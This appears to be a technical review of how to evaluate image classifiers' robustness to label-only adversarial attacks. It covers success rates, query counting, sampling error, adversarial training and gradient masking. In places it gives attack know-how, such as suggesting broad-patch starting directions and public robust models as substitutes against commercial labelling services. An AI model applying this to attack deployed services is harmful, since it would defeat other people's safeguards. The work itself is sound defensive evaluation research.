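If a paper claims a robust accuracy of 70% and a label-only attack brings it down to 60% on the same images, the claim is false. Anyone can check this by submitting the adversarial images to the model. But if the attack leaves accuracy at 70%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that white-box evaluation implies robustness to attackers with less access, "but not the other way around". A single wrong answer proves less when the classifier is randomised, because it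 may give the same image a different answer each time.

The median distance measured at a fixed budget is also an upper limit on the true median, because the closest image an attack finds can't be closer than $r(x)$. A better attack or a larger budget can only lower the measured median.

An evaluator who tries only one label-only attack might conclude that an undefended network is fairly robust. Chen and Gu attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. With 10,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump failed on 80.1% of the images and RayS failed on 0.2%. White-box PGD succeeded on every image.

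Using several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the evaluator combines their results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and two attacks succeed on 40 each, with 25 images in common. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they succeed on 55 images, which leaves 45%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count. They also warn against claims such as "defence A is stronger against attack X, and defence B against attack Y", because these don't show which defence is stronger overall.

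A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. For some networks, researchers can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a particular image. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on $R_{\text{true}}$, and accuracy under the best attack is an upper bound. When Carlini and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2019, the methods mostly worked on networks designed for the purpose, and the robustness they could prove was often orders of magnitude smaller than the best unproven defences appeared to have. The proofs also cover only the images tested.

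### Query averages that leave out the failures

Papers often report the mean or median number of queries per successful attack. These figures exclude failed attacks, which tend to involve the hardest images, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images can look efficient. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary needed more queries across a range of attacks.

In Chen and Gu's ResNet-50 test, for example, HopSkipJump's median was about a third lower than RayS's (183 queries versus 296), but it covers only 199 successfully attacked images, compared with 998 for RayS. The last column below includes the failures, assuming that each one used its whole budget of 10,000 queries.

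| Attack | Success rate | Median queries, successes only | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 14.2% | 656 | 1,345 | about 8,770 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 3,104 | about 7,520 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 183 | 750 | about 8,160 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 574 | about 590 |

By this count, HopSkipJump used about 41,000 queries for each success and RayS about 594. The median over all 1,000 images is also much lower for RayS, at close to 296, than for HopSkipJump, which failed on most of the images and has a median above 10,000. Sign-OPT has by far the highest median among successes in the table, although it succeeded on more images than Opt or HopSkipJump. Chen and Gu discuss this effect and remark that Opt's figures describe only the most vulnerable images.

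The same bias can make an attack look slower when its query budget grows. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, RayS had a median of 57 queries with a budget of 100, and 226 with a budget of 1,000. The median rose because the attack's success rate increased from 25% to 89.5%, and the additional successes were on harder images. A curve of success rate against queries avoids this bias because the rate is always calculated over all attacked images. Failing that, an evaluator can report the median over all images, or compare two attacks only on images where both succeed.

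### Sampling error

Label-only attacks are expensive to run, so researchers often test them on a few hundred images. The percentage they get then depends partly on which images they drew. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ images it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 50.5% for DPAttack and 44.5% for RayS, on 200 images. These rates correspond to 101 and 89 images. Each has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

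$$\sqrt{\frac{0.505 \times 0.495}{200} + \frac{0.445 \times 0.555}{200}} \approx 0.050 ,$$

or 5.0 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much in roughly 23% of such experiments. With the same percentages, it would take about 550 images per attack for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

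A paired comparison can get more out of the same 200 images. If both attacks ran on the same images, the images on which both succeeded or both failed don't help to decide which attack is better. Only the others do. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only DPAttack succeeded and $c$ the number on which only RayS did. The totals fix $b - c$ at 12, but not $b$ or $c$. If the attacks were equally good, $b - c$ would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{b + c}$. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the two attacks overlap:

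| Only DPAttack succeeded | Only RayS succeeded | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 44 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.5 |

The first row shows the result expected if the two attacks succeed independently of each other. Both attacks should do better on images near the boundary, so the true result is probably further down the table. The two percentages alone aren't enough to work out how far, which is a good reason for papers to publish the result for each image.

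Randomness in the attack adds to the uncertainty. On the undefended ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues report success rates for HopSkipJump of 20.0% with 300 queries, 16.5% with 400 and 20.5% with 500. An attack that succeeds within 300 queries has also succeeded within 400, so the success rate cannot fall within a single run, and these figures must come from separate runs. The dip of 3.5 points is a little less than one standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 200, so chance could easily explain it.

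A larger sample reduces the error only slowly. At a robust accuracy of 54%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 images, 1.6 with 1,000, and 0.5 with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Sampling error matters when the evaluator uses the tested images to estimate a percentage for the whole test set. It doesn't affect the one-sided bound for an individual image, because an adversarial image proves that bound however the evaluator chose the original.

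### Choices that decide the result

The attack should suit the norm used in the test. Chen and Gu tested under the ℓ∞ norm, and they note that Sign-OPT did poorly partly because it was designed for the ℓ2 norm. HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version succeeded on 99.7% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network but only 19.9% against ResNet-50. The images, limits and networks all differed, so the norm can't be the whole explanation. A good result on small images is weak evidence that an attack will work on large ones.

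The query budget should be large enough for the success curve to flatten. For an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but that attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. They suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises. Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries against defended models, and their curves flattened after about 10,000 iterations. A smaller budget may still be worth testing if a real service would cut the attacker off, but the result shows only what this attack can do with that many queries.

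A curve can also flatten because the attack has stopped making progress, so a flat curve doesn't show that the model is robust. This happened to HopSkipJump in Liu and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. Its success rate was 20.5% with both 500 and 1,000 queries, which passes the doubling test. It was still only 21% with 5,000 queries, by which point RayS had succeeded on every image.

**The perturbation limit in a test has to match the claim being tested.** A model adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255 isn't claimed to resist changes of 16/255, and a test at 4/255 overstates its robustness at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must stay within the norm and limit stated for the defence. An attack outside them can reveal useful facts about the model, but it doesn't refute the original claim. Defences built for different limits are also hard to compare. Dong and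 colleagues' CIFAR-10 models included two trained for 8/255 and one for 2/255, so no single limit would have matched the training of all three. Their curves cover a range of limits, which makes the comparison fairer.

Running an attack from several starting points helps because a label-only search can settle on a direction that isn't the best one. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which at least ten random starts proved effective, mainly for attacks that use gradients. The start can also matter a great deal for label-only attacks. Liu and colleagues varied only the starting direction of ADBA's search, with 500 queries per image against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. The success rate was 16.5% with Gaussian noise and 45% when every pixel value was raised equally. With DPAttack's search, success rates varied less across starts, from 42% to 50.5%. An evaluator who restarts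 an attack should keep the best result for each image and count the queries from every attempt, so ten restarts of 1,000 queries count as 10,000 queries.

The attack also has to fit the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original evaluations included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues used well-known techniques to reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences below what had been claimed. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had worked against an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks, and sometimes switched to score-based or label-only ones when gradients were hard to use.

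Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of attacks can replace adaptive attacks, because these "cannot be automated". Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their own checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, fail at least one.

One of their checks, running the same attack again without the defence, is especially useful when a label-only attack fails. If the attack still fails, the original failure can't be attributed to the defence. HopSkipJump's 19.9% on the undefended ResNet-50 would have exposed the problem immediately. They also suggest trying random noise on about a hundred images, with at least a few hundred thousand samples in total. This needs only labels, and if it finds adversarial images that the main attack missed, the main attack needs more work.

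Carlini and colleagues intended the checklist to be a living document, but the change log in its repository lists only two entries, both from its first week. Reporting is still uneven. Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper gives success rates at 13 budgets from 5 to 5,000 queries, enough to draw a curve, but its average query counts still exclude failed attacks.

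## How far does adversarial training hold these attacks back?

With about 1,000 queries per image, the best label-only attacks succeed roughly half as often on an adversarially trained ImageNet network as on an undefended one. On CIFAR-10, they succeed less than a quarter as often. Liu and colleagues measured this in 2026 by running DPAttack and its rivals against many undefended networks and two adversarially trained WideResNet networks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 200 images. TtBA, an attack from 2025, estimates the normal to the decision boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

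| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 49.5% | 4.5% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| TtBA | 77.5% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 3.5% |
| RayS | 93.5% | 20.5% | 89.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA | 97.0% | 20.0% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack, automatic block size | 97.0% | 21.0% | 97.5% | 48.5% |
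| DPAttack, best fixed block size | 98.0% | 22.5% | 95.5% | 50.5% |

Dong and colleagues had already found in 2019 that adversarially trained networks were the most robust of the 16 models they compared.

HopSkipJump's 10.5% success rate on the adversarially trained ImageNet network is weak evidence about the defence, because the attack also fails on four-fifths of the images when there is no defence. RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are better tests of the defence because they succeed on nearly every image when the networks are undefended.

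DPAttack's best results come from a version that uses one block size throughout, but Liu and colleagues could choose that size only after seeing which had the highest average success rate across query budgets. The automatic version chooses a block size for each image as it goes, which is closer to what a real attacker could do. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the automatic version succeeded on 42 of 200 images, only one more than RayS, an attack from 2020. It needed fewer queries, though, with a median of 83 per success compared with 222 for RayS.

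### Which images count

These success rates would be too high if the models had already misclassified some of the 200 images, because an attack on such an image succeeds at distance zero. The low rates in the table suggest that there were few such images. TtBA succeeded on only 3 images against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 7 against the ImageNet one. If every attack ran on the same images, the models had misclassified at most 3 and 7 of them beforehand.

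The rates therefore leave out one drawback of adversarial training, lower accuracy on unmodified images. Dong and colleagues' comparison includes a network with 64.3% accuracy on such images. If an attack succeeded on 30% of the images that such a network classifies correctly, the robust accuracy would be $0.643 \times 0.70$, or about 45%. More of the errors would come from ordinary mistakes than from the attack.

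### Inside and outside the training limit

The perturbation limit matters more than the choice of attack when interpreting these results. Liu and colleagues don't give a limit beside the results for the two adversarially trained networks, but they also report the ImageNet network's results at four limits, and the figures above match those for 0.05, or 12.75 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. That network was trained against changes of up to 8 levels, so the attacker could make changes about 1.6 times as large as the largest covered in training.

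| ℓ∞ limit | Levels out of 255 | ADBA | DPAttack, automatic | DPAttack, best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 26.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 45.0% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 85.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |

The first row lies just inside the training limit of 8/255. Interpolating between the first two rows gives a success rate of about 30% at that limit for the best fixed version. The other 20 or so percentage points of the 50.5% come from larger changes, which don't count against a claim of robustness at 8/255.

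The difference between the attacks also shrinks inside the limit. At a limit of 0.03, the best fixed version of DPAttack succeeded on 4 more of the 200 images than ADBA did, which is well within sampling error.

The limit for CIFAR-10 is less certain. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, and probably used it here too. If so, the 22.5% also overstates how often the attack would succeed at the usual limit of 8/255.

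The same table gives a rough idea of the distance to the boundary. DPAttack succeeds on about half of the images at a distance limit of 0.05, so the closest adversarial images it finds have a median distance of about 0.05. Against the undefended ResNet-50, it needs only 50 queries to do the same.

### Too few queries or too few mistakes

A longer attack might succeed on some of the images that survive 1,000 queries, and results on undefended networks show how large this effect can be. With 500 queries and a limit of 0.05, ADBA had a success rate of 49.5% and DPAttack between 55% and 62% against DeiT-B, a vision transformer with no adversarial training. Against the adversarially trained network, the rates with the same budget were 45% for ADBA and 50.5% for DPAttack. At this budget, an undefended transformer therefore looks almost as robust as a network trained to resist attack.

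The resemblance would probably disappear with a larger query budget. Liu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a large model that matches pictures to text descriptions, on photographs from ObjectNet. With 1,000 queries RayS succeeded on 51% of the images, not much more than on the adversarially trained ImageNet network. With 30,000 queries it succeeded on 96.5%. On another undefended transformer, ViT-B-32, its success rate rose from 71% at 1,000 queries to 99% at 10,000. Both models misclassified many inputs close to the original images, but RayS needed more queries to find them.

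Liu and colleagues give no matching series for the adversarially trained networks, and their results at the two budgets they do report for the ImageNet network are puzzling. ADBA's success rate was 45% with both 500 and 1,000 queries, and DPAttack's was 50.5% with both. Either both attacks stopped improving before 500 queries, or the two tables show the same runs and one lists the wrong budget. A plateau that early would be surprising, since Chen and Gu's curves for RayS on defended models kept rising until about 10,000 iterations. It seems safer to treat 50.5% as DPAttack's success rate with a few hundred queries than as its maximum.

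In Chen and Gu's test, RayS left their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 54.0% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network under white-box PGD. The 8-point gap is only a rough guide because the networks are different, although their accuracy on unmodified images was almost the same. The results suggest that a long label-only attack can find most of the errors that a simple white-box attack finds.

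### Fine and coarse changes

Adversarial training also seems to change which perturbations work. Liu and colleagues tried different starting directions for ADBA's search. On an undefended transformer, DPAttack's patterned noise and an equal increase in every pixel value both scored 75.5%. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, the patterned noise scored 28.5%, while the equal increase scored 45%.

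DPAttack worked best on the transformer with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and on the adversarially trained network with blocks of 16 by 16, which allow broader patches of light and dark. This may be because adversarial training removes much of the network's sensitivity to fine detail but less of its sensitivity to coarse changes. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't establish that training is the cause. An attacker facing an adversarially trained network would still do well to start with broad changes, such as the coloured squares that DPAttack also tries.

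Commercial services appear to be much easier targets. Liu and colleagues attacked four image-labelling services at a limit of 0.05. The automatic version of DPAttack succeeded on 100% of images against Imagga and Google, 75% against Tencent and 90% against Baidu, with about 20 queries per success. All four rates are higher than the 39.5% it reached with 20 queries on the undefended ResNet-50. A labelling service chooses among many tags, some of them nearly synonymous, so an attack may easily change the top label without causing a serious mistake. Still, the results give no sign that any of the four services was as well protected as a well-trained robust network.

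### Could training make the attacker's job easier?

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that adversarial training protects much less against label-only attackers than against white-box ones, and that it even gives some of them an advantage. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. For each attack they calculated what they call the robustness gain,

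$$\eta = \frac{\text{ℓ2 distance found on the adversarially trained network}}{\text{ℓ2 distance found on the regular network}} .$$

A gain of 1 means that the attack needs equally large changes on both networks, so training has achieved nothing against it.

The white-box attack was DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear near the image, moves to the point where that linear version would change its answer, and repeats from there until the real classifier's answer changes. Over 1,000 images, it needed a distance of 0.209 on the regular network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as far.

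Rahmati and colleagues then ran HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA on 300 images that both networks classified correctly. The gain from adversarial training was generally smaller than with DeepFool, and it rose as they allowed more queries. They conclude that the less an attacker knows about the classifier, the less adversarial training improves robustness. If this is right, white-box tests overstate how much adversarial training protects most services, since their attackers have limited knowledge of the classifier.

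They explain this geometrically, citing two 2019 papers, by Qin and colleagues and by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which found that adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter as well as more distant. On a perfectly flat boundary, the normal points the same way everywhere, so an attacker who estimates it at any boundary point has also found the direction of the shortest path from the original image to the boundary. On a curved boundary, the normal changes from point to point, so a good estimate at one point may be inaccurate at another.

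DeepFool's iteration counts support the premise. It took a median of 4 iterations on the regular network and 2 on the adversarially trained one, with maximums of 15 and 4. An attack that relies on linear approximations needs fewer of them when the classifier is closer to linear. The difference matters little to a white-box attacker, who can run a few more iterations with almost no extra computation, but a label-only attacker needs many queries for each estimate of the normal.

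### Why GeoDA gains more than HopSkipJump

GeoDA, which the same three researchers published with Pascal Frossard in 2020, relies more directly on a flat decision boundary than HopSkipJump does. Both attacks estimate the normal at a boundary point. HopSkipJump then steps along the estimated normal from that point, whereas GeoDA starts from the original image and moves along it until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, this is the shortest route to it.

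An example with two pixel values shows the difference. Suppose that the original is at $(0,0)$ and the classifier misclassifies every point inside a circle. The circle's nearest point to the original is $(0,1)$, so the true distance between them is 1. Both attacks start from the same point on the circle, 1.29 horizontally from the original, and are given the exact normal there. Near the original, a large circle is almost flat, while a small one is strongly curved.

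| Radius of the circle | Starting distance | After one GeoDA move | After one HopSkipJump round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

On the small circle, the normal at the starting point is 40 degrees off the best direction. GeoDA moves along this normal from the original and reaches the opposite side of the circle, hardly closer than before. On the large circle, the normal is less than 4 degrees off, and GeoDA finds almost exactly the nearest point in one move. HopSkipJump depends less on curvature but approaches the nearest point of a flat boundary more gradually. Its perfect result on the small circle is partly luck, because its step happens to end near the centre.

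Rahmati and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the regular network, GeoDA and HopSkipJump reached almost the same distances for a given number of queries, while on the adversarially trained network GeoDA's distances were much smaller. Both attacks were run on the same trained network and the same images, so the regular network's peculiarities can't explain this difference. It is the best evidence in the paper that flatness helps some label-only attacks. However, GeoDA is the researchers' own attack, and they report results for only one trained network.

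### What the robustness gain measures

The low values of $\eta$ are much weaker evidence. They depend on the distance $D$ that an attack finds, which is usually larger than the true distance $r$. The measured gain is

$$\eta = \frac{D_{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{regular}}} = \frac{r_{\text{trained}}}{r_{\text{regular}}} \times \frac{D_{\text{trained}}/r_{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{regular}}/r_{\text{regular}}} .$$

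The first factor is the real improvement in robustness. The second compares how far the attack overshoots the true distance on each network, as a proportion of that distance. If the attack overshoots by a larger factor on the regular network, $\eta$ understates the improvement.

This can easily happen without any difference in curvature. Take DeepFool's distances as the true ones and suppose that a label-only attack ends up the same distance $e$ too far away on both networks. The gain then depends heavily on $e$:

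| Excess distance $e$ | Found on the regular network | Found on the trained network | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.309 | 3.718 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1.209 | 4.618 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10.209 | 13.618 | 1.3 |

More queries reduce the excess, so $\eta$ rises with the budget. Rahmati and colleagues observed this pattern, and it appears here even though the two boundaries are equally easy to search and the real gain is always 17.3. An attack that has barely started will find large distances on both networks, and the ratio of those distances will be close to 1 however good the defence is.

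The excess can be very large. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) ran several label-only attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with about 500 queries each. The average ℓ2 distance was 48.8 for HopSkipJump and 49.7 for GeoDA, while DeepFool's average on Rahmati and colleagues' regular network was 0.209. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because the two experiments used different images and different versions of the network. Still, a factor of more than 200 leaves little doubt that 500 queries are far too few to measure the distance to the boundary. If the excess were the same on the trained network that DeepFool was run on, $\eta$ would be about 1.07.

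A low gain also doesn't mean that the attacker succeeds more often. In the third row of the table, $\eta$ falls to 3.8, but with an ℓ2 limit of 3 the attack would still succeed on the regular network and fail on the trained one. Rahmati and colleagues report that every attack needed larger perturbations on the trained network at every query budget they tried. Their data therefore give no reason to prefer a regular network, even against an attacker with few queries.

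DeepFool's value of 17 is also an estimate, because DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. It may come closer to the minimum on the network that is more nearly linear, in which case the real gain could be larger than 17.

### Other evidence on flat boundaries

Results on undefended networks partly test the flatness argument. Zheng and colleagues visualised the decision boundaries of several architectures and found that those of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were smoother than those of ResNet-50, which looked more fragmented. If GeoDA benefits from smooth boundaries, it should do better relative to HopSkipJump on transformers.

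Chistyakova and Pautov tested both kinds of network, and their results mostly agree with this prediction. On CIFAR-10, GeoDA's average ℓ2 distance was larger than HopSkipJump's on a ResNet-50 (3.39 versus 2.70) and smaller on a transformer (25.9 versus 40.2). On ImageNet, the two attacks' distances were almost equal on the ResNet-50, and GeoDA's was slightly smaller on the transformer. GeoDA used about 20% more queries in the CIFAR-10 transformer test, which may explain some of its lead there, and each average covers at most 100 images.

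However, Zheng and colleagues also found that the networks with smoother boundaries resisted query attacks better overall. A smooth boundary can make the normal easier to estimate but still be too far from the image for the attack to succeed. Smoothness can therefore give GeoDA an advantage over other attacks on the same network without necessarily making that network easier to attack.

The results for TtBA fit the argument less well. On ImageNet, its success rate fell from 32.5% on the undefended ResNet-50 to 3.5% on the adversarially trained network, while the rate for RayS, which doesn't estimate normals, only halved. If flatter boundaries greatly helped attacks that estimate the normal, TtBA's rate should have fallen proportionally less than RayS's. The comparison is an imperfect test, because Liu and colleagues used an ℓ∞ limit and a small query budget. TtBA needs many queries even without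 a defence, and took 5,000 to succeed on 67.5% of the ResNet-50 images.

An evaluation that uses only HopSkipJump can overestimate an adversarially trained network's ℓ2 robustness, because GeoDA finds adversarial images closer to the originals. The evaluation therefore also needs an attack that suits flat decision boundaries, such as GeoDA.

### Attackers who build a substitute

None of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested on adversarially trained networks uses a substitute model, which would supply gradients. CISA combines gradients from a substitute with labels from the target. Of the label-only attacks that Zheng and colleagues compared on an undefended ResNet-50, it had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries, for targeted and untargeted attacks in both norms.

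Chistyakova and Pautov's own attack also uses a substitute, which it trains on the target's labels for the original image and several hundred similar ones. It then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting image to the target. If the target still classifies the image correctly, the attack adds it to the substitute's training set, narrows the search region and starts again. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the attack finds an adversarial image for the target within a fixed number of rounds, provided that the substitute fits all its training labels with some margin, its gradients stay bounded, and the white-box attack on it succeeds in every round.

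The last condition can't always hold when adversarial training has worked. If $r(x)$ exceeds the attack's limit, the region contains no adversarial image. The target answers every query correctly, the substitute learns those answers, and the search region keeps shrinking around images that the substitute now classifies correctly. Eventually the white-box attack on the substitute fails, so the proof doesn't guarantee success against a network whose decision boundary has really moved. The experiments used only undefended networks, with an initial limit of 0.125, about four times the usual 8/255.

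**Public models may help an attacker against an adversarially trained target.** Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer better between models that share a training strategy, so an ordinary network is a poor substitute for an adversarially trained one. But adversarially trained networks are easy to download from RobustBench, a public library of defended models, where Liu and colleagues got their CIFAR-10 target. If a service used one of these networks unchanged, an attacker who recognised it could run a white-box attack offline and submit only the finished image. Even if the service trained its own network, a public model could provide a better starting direction than noise, so the success rate of about 30% at the training limit may understate what a well-prepared label-only attacker can achieve.

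## Which robustness claims did label-only attacks expose?

Label-only attacks have contradicted robustness claims for defensive distillation (2016) and for three variants of adversarial training from 2019 and 2020. In each case, PGD or a similar white-box attack had failed because the model's loss was a poor guide for finding adversarial examples, even though many of the images lay close to the decision boundary. White-box attacks with a better-chosen loss also contradicted the claims, and on the three newer defences they found many errors that the label-only attack had missed.

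### A flat loss beside a close boundary

An example with one pixel value shows how gradient masking can stop PGD without affecting a label-only attack. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into confidences. Suppose that a classifier chooses between cat and dog, and that the cat's logit exceeds the dog's by

$$z(x) = k\,(0.52 - x),$$

where $x$ is the pixel value and $k$ is a positive constant. Whatever $k$ is, the answer is "cat" below 0.52 and "dog" above it. The original image is a cat at $x = 0.50$. With a perturbation limit of 0.031, every value above 0.52 and up to 0.531 is an adversarial example.

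PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the true class. Here the loss and its slope are

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-z}) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{k}{1 + e^{z}} .$$

If $k = 10$, the slope at the original is 4.5. PGD raises $x$ in steps of, say, 0.007 and reaches a dog at 0.521 on the third step. If $k = 10{,}000$, then $z$ is 200 at the original and the slope is about $10^{-83}$. Most networks use single-precision arithmetic, which cannot represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the slope rounds to zero. PGD moves in the direction of the slope's sign, and zero has no sign, so the image doesn't change.

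A label-only attacker can start from an image at 0.90 that is known to be labeled "dog" and repeatedly halve the distance to the original. The images at 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.525 are all labeled "dog" too, so four queries produce an adversarial image at a distance of 0.025. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the labels are the same for both values of $k$ and this form of masking has no effect on a label-only attack.

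In this example, the classifier would already label about 18% of PGD's random starts as dogs. This seldom happens with images that have thousands of pixel values, because adversarial images usually fill a tiny share of the permitted region.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which automatically combines three white-box attacks and one score-based attack. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, and found that nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no label, made PGD work much better. An improved PGD on the original logits left 79.67% accuracy, hardly less than the 81.30% on unmodified images, while AutoAttack left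 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had largely avoided this problem in their own evaluation, since they had claimed only 43.17%.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation flattens the loss in much the same way. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing the confidences. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's confidences at that temperature, and then deploys the second network at $T = 1$. The inputs to the softmax are then $T$ times as large as they were in training. For example, with two classes and $T = 100$, a logit gap of 500 gives a confidence of 99.3% in training. After deployment, the same gap gives a confidence so close to 100% that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

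Brendel and colleagues report that, in the first tests, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then applied the same attacks to the logits instead of the confidences, and the success rate returned to almost 100%. The defence had therefore failed before the Boundary Attack was tested on it in 2017, but the Boundary Attack needed neither logits nor gradients.

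Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks with the same architecture, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels). They report the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. The last column below converts this to an ordinary ℓ2 distance for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Median squared distance per value | ℓ2 distance |
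|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0036 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, distilled | 0.0042 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0000056 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.000013 | 0.20 |

A one-step gradient attack that worked on both ordinary networks failed on both distilled ones. Brendel and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack's distances as "fairly similar" with and without distillation. That fits the MNIST result, but on CIFAR-10 the distance grew by about half. Distillation trains a new network, so the decision boundary may have moved a little, or the attack may have stopped further from it. Either way, the protection was slight. At least half of the distilled network's CIFAR-10 images had an adversarial example at less than half the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for that dataset.

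### HopSkipJump against three defences

The Boundary Attack needs an average of 1.2 million queries per image on an undefended ImageNet network. Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that a label-only attacker could defeat distillation with far fewer. They tested HopSkipJump on MNIST, where they considered defences such as adversarial training most effective. They attacked a distilled network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a region-based classifier. The region-based classifier draws random points from a small cube around the submitted image, classifies each of them and returns the majority label.

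| Defence | Norm and limit | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Distillation | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Distillation | ℓ2, 3.0 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | ℓ2, 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

Distillation seems to have barely hindered the attacker. Chen and Gu report that on a different, undefended MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 91.2% of images at the same ℓ∞ limit with up to 10,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well on the distilled network as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The Boundary Attack did not succeed on any image with 1,000 queries.

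Region-based classification slowed HopSkipJump somewhat. The defense's random votes disrupted the attack's binary search near the boundary, so Chen and colleagues had to make the search less precise. With 10,000 or more queries, HopSkipJump still matched a white-box attack that handles the randomness by taking the gradient at a randomly chosen nearby point.

Only adversarial training held up against HopSkipJump, and even there the attack's 11.0% success rate was higher than the 7.4% of the basic iterative method, a white-box attack that resembles PGD. This suggests adversarial training also left the gradients slightly misleading. Croce and Hein's results for what appears to be the same network support this. The best of AutoAttack's gradient-based components left 90.57% accuracy, and five restarts of the improved PGD with cross-entropy left 89.40%. Square Attack, which changes random squares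 of the image and uses the model's scores instead of gradients, left 88.56%. All four of AutoAttack's components together left 88.50%.

HopSkipJump's success rate corresponds to a robust accuracy of 87.58%. If Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, as in their other MNIST tests, the difference from AutoAttack's 88.50% is within sampling error. With 50,000 queries, this label-only attack was therefore about as strong as AutoAttack on this network.

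### Three defences that seemed to beat adversarial training

By 2020, several new defences claimed much higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than standard adversarial training. Chen and Gu tested three of them with RayS, the attack that searches directions made up of +1s and −1s. All three are themselves forms of adversarial training, but they perturb the training images differently:

- Sensible Adversarial Training stops perturbing a training image as soon as the model gets it wrong.
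- Feature Scattering perturbs the training images without using their labels.
- Adversarial Interpolation uses interpolation to generate both the perturbed images and new labels for them.

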